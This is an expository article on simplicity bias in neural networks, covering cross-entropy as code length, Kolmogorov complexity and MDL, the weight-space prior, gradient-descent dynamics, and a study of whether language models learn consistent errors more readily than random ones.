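# Simplicity bias in neural networks and whether language models favour consistent content

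## Prediction, compression and what "simple" means

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a trained neural network to fit its data with a simpler function when more complex ones would fit equally well. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Modern networks have enough weights to memorise their training examples, including the noise, yet they usually do well on examples they were not trained on. Many researchers attribute this to simplicity bias. For a language model, predicting text well and compressing it well are the same task, and text with regular patterns is easier to compress. If a language model is in effect a compressor, it should learn material that follows a pattern more readily than material that contradicts itself at random, whether or not the material is true. This inference has gaps, which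 are hard to see without a few definitions.

### Learning to predict the next token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model works through a very large body of text. At each position the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token actually there. A confident correct prediction therefore costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss:

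loss(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(next token | tokens so far)

Here θ stands for the weights and n for the number of positions. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, it computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of text, and at what rate. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the procedure on another batch. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that minimising this loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, which means finding the weights that make the training text as probable as possible.

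The formula doesn't refer to truth or simplicity. When a context occurs many times in the data, a model gets the lowest loss by copying the observed proportion of each continuation. Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" in three documents and with "Sydney" in a fourth. The loss is then lowest when the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.75 and Sydney 0.25. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls these proportions the empirical next-token distribution. A model that only reproduces them is frequency matching, meaning that it gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training data. But most long contexts that a model is given in use never occurred in its training text, so there are no proportions to copy.

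### Why a learner needs an inductive bias

Training data alone do not determine a function's answers on unseen inputs. Seven binary digits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 functions that assign a yes or no to each input. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the answers to 64 of these inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, that fit the training data perfectly, and for any given unseen input, exactly half of them answer yes and the rest answer no. A learner that picked among them at random would do no better than chance, and neither did the unbiased learner in the comparison.

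All the remaining functions agree on the 64 examples, so studying those examples more closely would not help to choose between them. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one fitting function rather than another. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner does equally badly on average across all possible target functions, so no bias helps everywhere. A bias towards simple functions helps only where the targets are fairly simple, and Mingard and colleagues found that their networks performed poorly on very complex ones.

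A bias need not forbid anything. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with points that lie on a straight line. A polynomial of high degree can pass through all of them in many ways, with any amount of wiggling in between. One remedy is to ban the higher powers. Wilson keeps them and adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the power:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j · w_j², with γ greater than 1

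where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. The straight line has zero coefficients from x² upwards, so it incurs the smallest penalty and wins, while the curves remain available should the data call for them. Wilson's name for a preference that ranks functions without excluding any is a soft inductive bias.

The polynomial's loss includes an explicit preference for simplicity. The pretraining loss has no comparable term, although engineers often add a mild penalty on large weights. Networks nevertheless behave much as if it had one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives one answer to why they succeed, which is that they have an implicit inductive bias towards simple functions that generalise well, but adds that the explanation will depend on particular properties of deep learning and of natural data. It is not obvious what "simple" means for a network. The degree of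 a polynomial is a natural measure of its complexity, but the number of weights in a network is a poor one, because the same network can compute a trivial function or an intricate one. Simplicity is therefore usually measured in bits.

### Cross-entropy is code length

In 1948 Claude Shannon showed how to match codes to probabilities. The ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, so more likely messages get shorter codes. The code length of data under a predictor is the number of bits needed to transmit the data using that predictor, which equals −log₂ of the probability the predictor assigns to the data.

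Take the three tokens "The cat slept", and suppose that a model gives them these probabilities in turn:

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 |
| cat | 1/8 | 3 |
| slept | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequence has probability 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/64, and −log₂(1/64) is 6 bits, the sum of the last column. The values in that column are also the model's cross-entropy losses on the three tokens, using base-2 logarithms. Most software uses natural logarithms, so its losses have to be divided by 0.693 to give bits. If further training raises the probability of "cat" from 1/8 to 1/2, the loss on that token falls by 2 bits and the message shrinks from 6 bits to 4. The better a model predicts text it has not yet seen, the shorter the message needed to encode that text.

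The code lengths are literal, because arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns any predictor into a working compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) shows how this works by encoding the word AIXI with a three-letter alphabet. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first letter: 0.45 for A, 0.3 for I and 0.25 for X. The first letter is A, so the encoder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the encoder divides the remaining interval in those proportions. The second letter is I, so the encoder keeps the part from 0.09 to 0.36. The last two letters narrow the interval to between 0.322 and 0.341.

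The width of that last interval, 0.019, is the product of the four probabilities. Any number inside it identifies the word, so the encoder sends a short binary fraction that falls there, 0101010. This takes 7 bits, compared with 32 in ordinary text storage. The ideal length, −log₂ 0.019, is about 5.7 bits, and rounding adds less than two bits however long the message is. To decode, the receiver runs the same model and makes the same divisions. The number lies in A's part, so the first letter is A. The receiver then uses the model's probabilities after A to make the next division, and repeats this for each remaining letter.

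Delétang and colleagues applied the method to a gigabyte of Wikipedia with Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion weights. The text shrank to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, a common compression program. However, the receiver also needs a copy of Chinchilla to decompress the text. At two bytes per weight, the model and the compressed text together are about 140 times as large as the original.

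### Paying for the model

How to count the model is the question behind every formal notion of simplicity in this field. The most sweeping answer is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. In the notation of Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*,

K(X) = min { |p| : U(p) = X }

where U is a fixed universal computer, p a program and |p| its length in bits. This measure charges for everything needed to reproduce X exactly, pattern and exception alike, and charges nothing for running time. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself, by a counting argument: there are too few short programs to go round, and fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

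No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program gives an upper bound, but there is no general way to show that a shorter one does not exist. Experiments therefore use substitutes, such as the output size of a standard compressor. The value also depends, up to a constant, on the choice of U, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length. What counts as simple thus depends in part on the learner.

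Minimum description length (MDL), a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, gives up the search over all programs. It tells the modeller to choose, from some agreed family, the model that minimises the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. The direct way to carry this out is a two-part code, a description that first states the model and then the data encoded with that model:

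L(D) = min over M of [ L(M) + L(D | M) ]

A two-part code describes data by specifying a model and then whatever the model fails to predict. The length of this description is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Pan and colleagues interpret language model training as this kind of code, in which the network is the first part and the text, encoded with the network's help, is the second.

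In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use the two-part code as a theory of simplicity bias. The first part has a fixed length, while the second grows with the number of examples, N. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to state and needs an extra half bit for every example, while an accurate rule takes 600 bits to state and needs no extra bits. The crude rule gives the shorter total below N = 1,000, and the accurate rule does above it. On this account, enough evidence can overcome a preference for simplicity. The theory describes an ideal compressor, and experiments have to test whether real networks follow it.

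The two-part code does not specify how to encode the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the standard objection that the same model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another. The obvious code for a network, 32 bits per weight, makes the description absurdly long. Blier and Ollivier (2018) calculated in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a network of a million weights would then take 32 million bits. That is roughly 200 times the number needed to send the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, without a model.

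The prequential code avoids the problem by never sending the weights. It transmits data item by item, each encoded by a model trained on the items already sent:

L_preq(D) = − Σ log₂ p(item i | model trained on items 1 to i−1)

Blier and Ollivier explain prequential coding with two correspondents, Alice and Bob. Both have the same images, but only Alice has the labels. They agree beforehand on a network, its starting weights and a training procedure, including the random numbers. Alice sends the first labels uncompressed. Both train on them, and Alice uses the resulting model to encode the next batch. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels and can train the same final network as Alice. Every bad prediction made while learning adds to the length of the code, so a function that takes many examples to learn has a longer code. Blier and Ollivier needed 4,100 bits to encode the 60,000 labels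 of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, compared with 199,000 bits without a model.

Part of the prequential code length describes the data and part describes the model. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) isolate the model's part by subtracting the code length of the same data under the final model. The difference, called the regret, plays the role that L(M) plays in the two-part code. They prove that, when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, suitably defined. In their image experiments, the regret also correlated with the network's error on new data, with coefficients above 0.9.

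These definitions limit the sense in which training is compression. The loss on text that a network has already trained on measures only the second part of a two-part code, L(D | M). A large enough network can drive that part close to zero by memorising, even when the labels are random. Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random labels for MNIST and used a code that also counts the bits needed to describe the weights. The total settled at the number of bits needed to send the labels with no model at all. The loss does not include the length of the model's description. If trained networks behave as though it did, the reason must lie in the network or in the way it learns.

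### A corpus that contradicts itself

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) built collections of 5,000 mathematical problems in which each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked answer and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct answer expands the bracket to 6x + 15, then subtracts 4x to get 2x + 15.

The wrong answers are divided into two collections, one with random errors and the other with coherent errors. A random error is a false answer drawn separately for each problem from many possible ones. In this example, the derivation is correct until the last line, which gives 2x + 11. Coherent errors come from applying one wrong rule throughout. For brackets, the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which multiplies only the first term. It turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, making the final answer 2x + 5, and produces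 the same kind of error in every other problem of that type. A reader who has worked out the rule can predict each wrong answer from the problem, which is impossible with random errors. A compressor therefore needs to encode the wrong rule only once, but needs new bits for every random error.

Correct and wrong answers are equally frequent in both collections and share a format. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of one half in either case, so a different probability would suggest that something besides frequency affects its predictions. The design also separates truth from consistency. Consistent content consists of statements, true or false, that follow a shared pattern, so that some of them help to predict others. This includes both the correct answers and the coherent errors. The random errors are scattered content, which varies without a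 pattern that the learner can find.

### Two separate questions

Simplicity bias might come from the architecture, if most settings of the weights compute simple functions, or from gradient descent, if its small steps reach simple functions before complex ones. The question of where the bias comes from applies to neural networks in general, and much of the work on it uses images or binary strings rather than language.

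Knowing where simplicity bias comes from does not settle whether it determines what a language model learns. Other factors could determine this instead, including how often a statement occurs in the training text and how much capacity the model has to store it. A model could have a strong bias towards simple functions and still learn facts in order of their frequency. It could also favour consistent text for a reason unrelated to any built-in bias towards short descriptions, because each statement that follows a pattern is another training example for the other statements that follow it.

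## The view that the bias is built into the architecture

A group of physicists around Ard Louis at the University of Oxford has made the fullest case that simplicity bias comes from the architecture. They argue that far more settings of the weights compute simple functions than complex ones, and that training mostly finds functions that many settings compute. Gradient descent is still needed to find weights that fit the data in a reasonable time. But it doesn't have to be biased towards simple functions itself if most of the settings that fit the data already compute them.

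### What random weights compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, studied networks before any training. The parameter-function map in their title is the map from a network's weights to the function those weights compute. Many different weight settings lead to the same function, and some functions have many more settings than others. The prior P(f) measures this:

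P(f) = probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f

The weights usually come from a bell curve centred on zero, much like a network's initial weights before training. P(f) is then the share of weight space that produces the function f, with more likely weights counting for more.

To estimate the prior, Valle Pérez and his co-authors used a small network that takes seven binary digits and answers yes or no. Its answers to all 128 possible inputs, written in order, form a string of 128 bits that identifies the function completely. If random weights favoured none of the 2^128 possible functions, ten billion draws would almost certainly give ten billion different functions. In fact the same functions came up again and again. Ranked by how often they appeared, their frequencies closely followed a formula with no adjustable constants:

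P(function of rank r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128)

By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws and the thousandth most common for about one in 89,000. If the formula holds for every function, their probabilities differ by up to 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of ten billion draws can confirm it only for the most common functions. Drawing the weights from other distributions made very little difference.

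The common functions were also simple. As a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, the researchers used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a method from 1976. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into "words", starting a new word whenever the current stretch stops matching something earlier in the string. A repetitive string therefore has few words. For a string x of n bits, the complexity is

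K(x) = log₂(n) · (words in x + words in x reversed) / 2

except that a string of only zeros or only ones gets the value log₂(n). Here log₂(n) is 7, so a function that answers no to everything has a complexity of 7. A function whose answers alternate down the list splits into three words (0, then 1, then all the rest) and has a complexity of 21.

Every function that came up often had a low complexity on this measure. The measure is partly arbitrary because it depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. But the result does not seem to depend on that order, since P(f) also fell as the shortest logical formula for the function grew longer. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same relation in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, using an approximation to estimate the probabilities. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd proved a related result in *Random deep neural networks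 are biased towards simple functions* (2018). Random networks tend to compute functions with low sensitivity, meaning that small changes to the input seldom change the answer.

### Why simple functions should be common

The coding theorem, a result about random programs, makes this pattern less surprising. Suppose a universal computer runs random bits as its program. Any particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^−l. An object with Kolmogorov complexity K has a program of K bits, so the computer outputs that object with probability at least 2^−K. In 1974, Leonid Levin proved the harder half of the theorem, that this probability is not much higher than 2^−K.

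A neural network is not a universal computer, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for maps that always produce an output. Anyone who knows the map can run it on every possible input and work out the probability P(x) of each output x. They can then build an ideal code in which x takes about −log₂ P(x) bits. This code is one way of describing x, and the shortest description cannot be longer:

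K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + constant

Strictly, this is the complexity of x for someone who already has the map. If the map itself has a short description, having it saves few bits and the ordinary complexity is almost the same. The parameter-function map passes this test, because a short program can read in the weights and evaluate the network on each input. Rearranging the inequality, and allowing for the use of a computable substitute for K, gives the bound

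P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling on a function's probability by the same factor. Dingle and colleagues found that bounds of this form worked well for systems as different as the folding of RNA molecules and a model of financial trading.

The bound rules out functions that are both complex and common, but a simple function can still be rare. The bound also does not show that a given map is biased. If all 2^128 functions had the same tiny probability, none would exceed the bound. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) states that a map need not be biased, but that if it is, the bias follows the bound. The evidence that networks are biased therefore comes from the sampling experiments, while the theory explains the form the bias takes.

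### Turning the bias down

In the 2018 experiments, networks with the simplicity bias generalised well on simple targets, but some other property of those networks might have been responsible. To test whether the bias was the cause, Mingard and colleagues varied it by changing the activation function.

Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The most familiar one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With ReLU, the spread of the random weights hardly affects the bias towards simple functions. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1. In deep tanh networks, large weights cause a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias weakens.

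The main experiment used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units and the same seven binary inputs. The researchers drew 10^8 sets of weights to estimate the prior at each of several weight standard deviations from 1 to 8. At a standard deviation of 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. At 8, the bias was weaker, but the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

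They then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points at each of the two spreads, until each network got all 64 training inputs right. On simple targets, the networks with a spread of 8 made significantly more errors on the other 64 inputs than those with a spread of 1. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds did badly. At a spread of 1, the function the networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while at 8 they usually learned functions more complex than the target.

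In another test, with 100 training inputs, the researchers discarded every learned function above a complexity limit, which they gradually raised. An unbiased learner's error rose steadily with the limit, because it had more ways to fit the data wrongly. The error of networks with a spread of 1 hardly changed once the limit passed the target's complexity, because they seldom learned complex functions. In 10,000 samples, these networks produced no solution with a complexity above about 70, and networks with a spread of 8 produced none below about 70.

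A larger spread also gives gradient descent a different starting point, so this comparison alone does not rule out a contribution from training. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the results from the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. They multiplied this probability, for the best functions at each level of complexity, by the probability that random weights produce a function of that complexity. The products reproduced the main trends in what the trained networks had learned, at both spreads and for several sizes of training set. Other experiments test the same idea more strictly by comparing random sampling directly with training.

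There is disagreement about how far the result extends beyond such small networks. In the article's *Peer Review File*, one referee called the seven-input set-up "extremely unrealistic" and stayed opposed to publication. The researchers replied that their network can express all 2^128 functions and can easily overfit, which is the puzzle they set out to explain, and that infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. They also trained larger tanh networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. More layers and a wider spread again led to more errors, and the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank when a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels were wrong. These image results are consistent with the small-network result, but the networks were too large to repeat the full calculation.

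### Why a slightly weaker bias can fail

It may seem odd that a factor of 10^25 in favour of simple functions is not enough. The reason is that complex functions are so numerous. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so each extra bit doubles their number. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the growth and the decline cancel:

2^K functions × 2^−K each = 1, whatever the value of K

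Random weights are then about as likely to give a function of one complexity as of another. At a spread of 1, the measured prior had a nearly flat distribution over complexity. If the probability of each function instead falls more slowly with its complexity K, as 2^(−αK) with α below 1, the total probability at complexity K is 2^((1−α)K). This total grows with K, so random weights mostly produce complex functions, as they did at a spread of 8.

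Training data eliminate most of the wrong functions, and a rough calculation shows when that is enough. If the target has complexity 20 and there are 64 training examples with yes-or-no answers, each example rules out about half of the remaining functions unrelated to the target. Of the 2^120 functions of complexity 120, about 2^56 still fit all the examples. The table compares their combined weight with the target's.

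| Probability proportional to | Weight of the target | Combined weight of fitting functions with K = 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−K | 2^−20 | 2^−64 |
| 2^(−0.9K) | 2^−18 | 2^−52 |
| 2^(−0.5K) | 2^−10 | 2^−4 |

In the first two rows, the target far outweighs the complex functions. In the third row, the complex functions outweigh the target by a factor of 64, so a learner that picks functions in proportion to their weight will probably get the unseen inputs wrong.

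With only 128 inputs, then, a bias that is 10% too weak in the exponent does little harm. Even a 1% shortfall can do serious harm when there are many more possible inputs than training examples. If a network sorts a million possible images into two classes after seeing 1,000 of them, about 2^999,000 functions with a complexity near one million still fit the training data. Under the 2^−K prior, their combined weight is about 2^−1,000, far less than the 2^−500 of a target function with complexity 500. Under 2^(−0.99K), their combined weight is 2^9,000, far more than the target's 2^−495. Real tasks have far more possible inputs than this, which is why Mingard and colleagues expect a learner with even a slightly weaker bias to end up with one of the many complex functions that fit its data.

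Too strong a bias would also be a problem, because the network could not learn complex targets. The researchers could not test this because they found no way to strengthen the bias by much. Their argument also needs a measure of complexity by which real-world targets are simple, and whether any such measure is justified is a separate philosophical question.

### From volume to bits

A function that occupies a larger volume of weight space can be described in fewer bits, because its weights can be specified less precisely. Suppose a network has a single weight between 0 and 1, and every value from 0.5 to 0.625 produces the same behaviour. This region is one eighth of the range, so three binary digits are enough to specify it. In general, a region that fills a fraction V of weight space takes about −log₂ V bits to specify.

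This suggests a way to charge for the model in a two-part code. Instead of paying 32 bits for every weight, the sender pays −log₂ P(f) bits for the function. The same idea leads to a guarantee about errors. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights give the right answer on all m training examples. For a learner that picks among the fitting functions in proportion to the prior, a theorem from the 1990s, in a version that Valle Pérez and colleagues adapted, limits the expected error ε on new examples:

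−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. It depends on ln(1/P(U)), the code length of the training labels under the untrained architecture, and not on the number of weights. For 10,000 MNIST digits in two classes, a convolutional network had an error of 2.3%, and the upper bound was 13.4%. That bound corresponds to a code length of about 2,000 bits for the 10,000 labels. On CIFAR-10 the error was 32.0% and the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing. Applying the theorem to real training assumes that gradient descent picks almost evenly among the weights that fit the training data, and the researchers said this assumption most needed testing.

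A 2025 extension of MDL puts the link between volume and bits on a firmer footing. Classical MDL theory assumes that different weights always give different predictions. Neural networks break this assumption, since it is often possible to change many weights together without any effect on the output. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, covers such models. It looks at the volume of weights whose loss lies within ε of the minimum, and at how fast that volume shrinks as ε does:

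V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, or the local learning coefficient when it describes the region around a particular trained network. Halving the tolerance ε means that specifying the weights takes about λ more bits. With two weights and a bowl-shaped loss, λ is 1. If one of the weights has no effect, the bowl becomes a long valley and λ drops to 1/2. For a bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2, but it can be far smaller in networks with much redundancy.

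Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that a two-part code built on these volumes needs only about λ log n more than the ideal code for n data items. The length added for the model therefore depends on λ rather than on the raw number of weights. The researchers also tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. In models with up to 6.9 billion weights, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of distinct values that a model needed rose linearly with its estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98). A measure of volume therefore tracks how far the weights of these models can be compressed. However, the coefficient generally rose during training, so the result is not evidence that training tends towards large regions. The estimates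 are also sensitive to the method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure volumes in weight space to investigate the volume hypothesis. This is the claim that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the space. Starting from a trained network, they moved the weights in a random direction until the predictions had changed by a fixed small amount, and recorded the distance. They repeated this in many directions to estimate the volume of the surrounding region. The few directions in which the region extends very far account for most of its volume, and random choices nearly always miss them, so the researchers used information from the optimiser to favour directions in which the predictions change slowly.

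For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of drawing an equivalent network at random as one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits per weight. Listing the weights at 32 bits each would take fewer bits, so the figure cannot be close to the length of the model's shortest description. The method tends to underestimate volumes, and they do not know by how much.

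Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute figures. The estimated volume shrank as the language model learned, as expected if the model's description was getting longer. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image networks on CIFAR-10, one of them with an added incentive to do badly on a set of held-out pictures. Both fitted their training data, but the network with the added incentive generalised worse and ended up in a smaller region. Its region had been the larger of the two for much of training, until it began to overfit. They regard these results as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but think its strongest form, in which training samples weights exactly in proportion to the prior and the fit, is probably false for real networks.

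### Which architectures have the bias

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues investigated which parts of a network's architecture might supply the bias. They gave each network random weights, fed it a grid of points and treated the outputs as a picture. A simple function produces a smooth picture, while a complex one produces something like static. They measured complexity in several ways, including the frequencies in the picture and its size after Lempel-Ziv compression, and the measures agreed closely.

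ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. Networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations computed much more complex functions as depth or weight size increased. The number of units per layer had no effect. Two other common components pushed towards simplicity. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, kept complexity low with every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signal inside the network, removed the influence of weight size. Components that multiply signals together raised complexity.

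These findings support the Oxford group's main point, because the bias is there before any training. They also show that not all neural networks have it. Teney and colleagues built a network out of sine waves, and it has no preference for low frequencies. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless because it lacks the bias. They argue that deep learning works as well as it does partly because engineers settled on components that happen to favour simple functions.

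A strong preference for simplicity can also be a handicap. Teney and colleagues could make a network prefer more complex functions by changing the activation function or the size of the weights. This helped with arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, because the target function is complex. It could also reduce shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Networks that store a single image or three-dimensional shape already use activations very different from ReLU, because they have to reproduce fine detail.

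Language models are transformers, which contain both kinds of component. Residual connections and layer normalisation favour simple functions, while attention layers multiply signals together. The simplifying components seem to have the stronger effect, since transformers with random weights produced sequences of low complexity. Changes to the architecture could alter this too. A built-in bias is therefore plausible for language models, but how much of their behaviour it explains remains unclear. Mingard and colleagues themselves suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the optimiser introduces.

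## The view that gradient descent supplies the bias

The main alternative to the Oxford group's account is that gradient descent reaches simple functions before complex ones, regardless of how much of weight space each kind occupies. The argument for this view starts with an exact calculation for a simplified network.

### Why some patterns take longer to learn

The simplification is to treat the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights. This is a good approximation for very wide networks, whose weights hardly move during training. Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and let r be the list of errors (prediction minus target) on the training examples. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the errors to

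r(t+1) = r(t) − ηK r(t)

The neural tangent kernel, K, is a table with a row and a column for each training example. The entry in row i and column j measures how strongly correcting the prediction on example j also changes the prediction on example i.

Certain patterns of error, the eigenvectors of K, shrink at each step without changing shape. For pattern i, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ_i, where λ_i is the pattern's eigenvalue. After t small steps,

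error along pattern i ≈ (initial error along pattern i) · exp(−ηλ_i t)

Two training examples are enough to see what the eigenvalues mean. Suppose the two inputs are nearly alike, so that K has 0.505 on its diagonal and 0.495 elsewhere. If both predictions are too high by the same amount, the two corrections reinforce each other, and λ = 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. If one prediction is too high and the other too low, the corrections nearly cancel, and λ = 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. With η = 0.01, the errors shrink as follows:

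| Steps | Shared error remaining (λ = 1) | Opposite error remaining (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 460 | 1% | 95.5% |
| 4,600 | practically none | 63% |
| 46,000 | practically none | 1% |

The network learns what the two inputs have in common a hundred times faster than what sets them apart. Repetition also speeds up learning. If an otherwise isolated example occurs m times in the training set, its copies all change the network in the same way, and its eigenvalue becomes m times as large. A large eigenvalue can therefore come from a pattern shared by many different examples or from repeated copies of the same example.

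### Low frequencies first

Any curve can be written as a sum of waves, and a smooth curve consists mostly of slow, low-frequency ones. Spectral bias is a network's tendency to fit the low frequencies of its target before the high ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lowest frequencies first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest.

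One explanation uses the neural tangent kernel. For some architectures, low-frequency patterns have the kernel's large eigenvalues (*Spectral methods*, 2026), so gradient descent learns them faster. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) reports that in shallow, very wide networks, the time needed to learn a wave of frequency k is proportional to k², so frequency 10 takes a hundred times as long as frequency 1.

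Rahaman and his co-authors also looked for the effect in handwritten digits by adding a wave to the training targets of a two-class MNIST task. They then tested the network on held-out digits with clean targets. A low-frequency wave did lasting damage to the network's performance, but a high-frequency wave hardly affected its best score, because the network learned the digits before it fitted the wave. With further training it fitted the wave too, and its performance on the clean targets got worse.

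In these results, the bias does not come from gradient descent alone. K depends on the architecture and the initial weights, so its eigenvalues are set before training begins, and the differences between them determine the order of learning under gradient descent. Gradient descent also does not produce the bias in every network, as the sine-wave network of Teney and colleagues shows. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes that the bias also occurs with L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton optimisers (procedures for updating the weights). When Rahaman and colleagues randomly disturbed the weights of a trained network, the high frequencies were disrupted most, which suggests that the weights producing them occupy a small volume, a point on which the two accounts agree.

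### Networks that start with small weights

The linear approximation fails when the weights move far from where they started, as they must if they begin close to zero. The simplest case is a chain of two weights, a and b, whose product should reach a target strength s. With squared error, gradient descent changes them at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight's growth depends on the size of the other, so two tiny weights grow slowly at first. While both are small, they grow roughly as exp(st), where s is the strength of the pattern and t is time, so they become noticeable after a time proportional to 1/s. A pattern of strength 1 therefore emerges in a tenth of the time taken by one of strength 0.1. The loss stays on a plateau, drops when the first pattern emerges, and then settles on the next plateau. Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the slope is zero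 but the loss can still decrease in some direction.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended this account to convolutional networks and networks with attention. In its framework, a simple function is one that needs few hidden units, and the network in effect uses more units as training goes on. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proved that the features of a two-layer network with small initial weights soon cluster around a few directions. These directions do not depend on the size of the hidden layer, so a very wide layer at first behaves much like a narrow one. The paper also found that the bias becomes stronger later in training on data with an XOR-like pattern, where neither of two inputs predicts the label on its own.

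The theory is incomplete for deeper networks. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) showed that on the best route for the first escape from zero weights, the weight matrices tend to be dominated by a single direction, especially in the deeper layers. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet established the step-by-step pattern for all of training in deeper networks.

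### What happens after the data are fitted

Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent continues to change the weights after a classifier has every training example right. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where it goes in the case of a linear classifier, which multiplies the input x by weights w and answers according to the sign of the result. If one such classifier separates the two classes perfectly, infinitely many usually do. They proved that the weights grow as

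w(t) = ŵ · log t + a much smaller remainder

where ŵ is the smallest set of weights for which every example satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1, with y equal to 1 or −1 for the two classes. This is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

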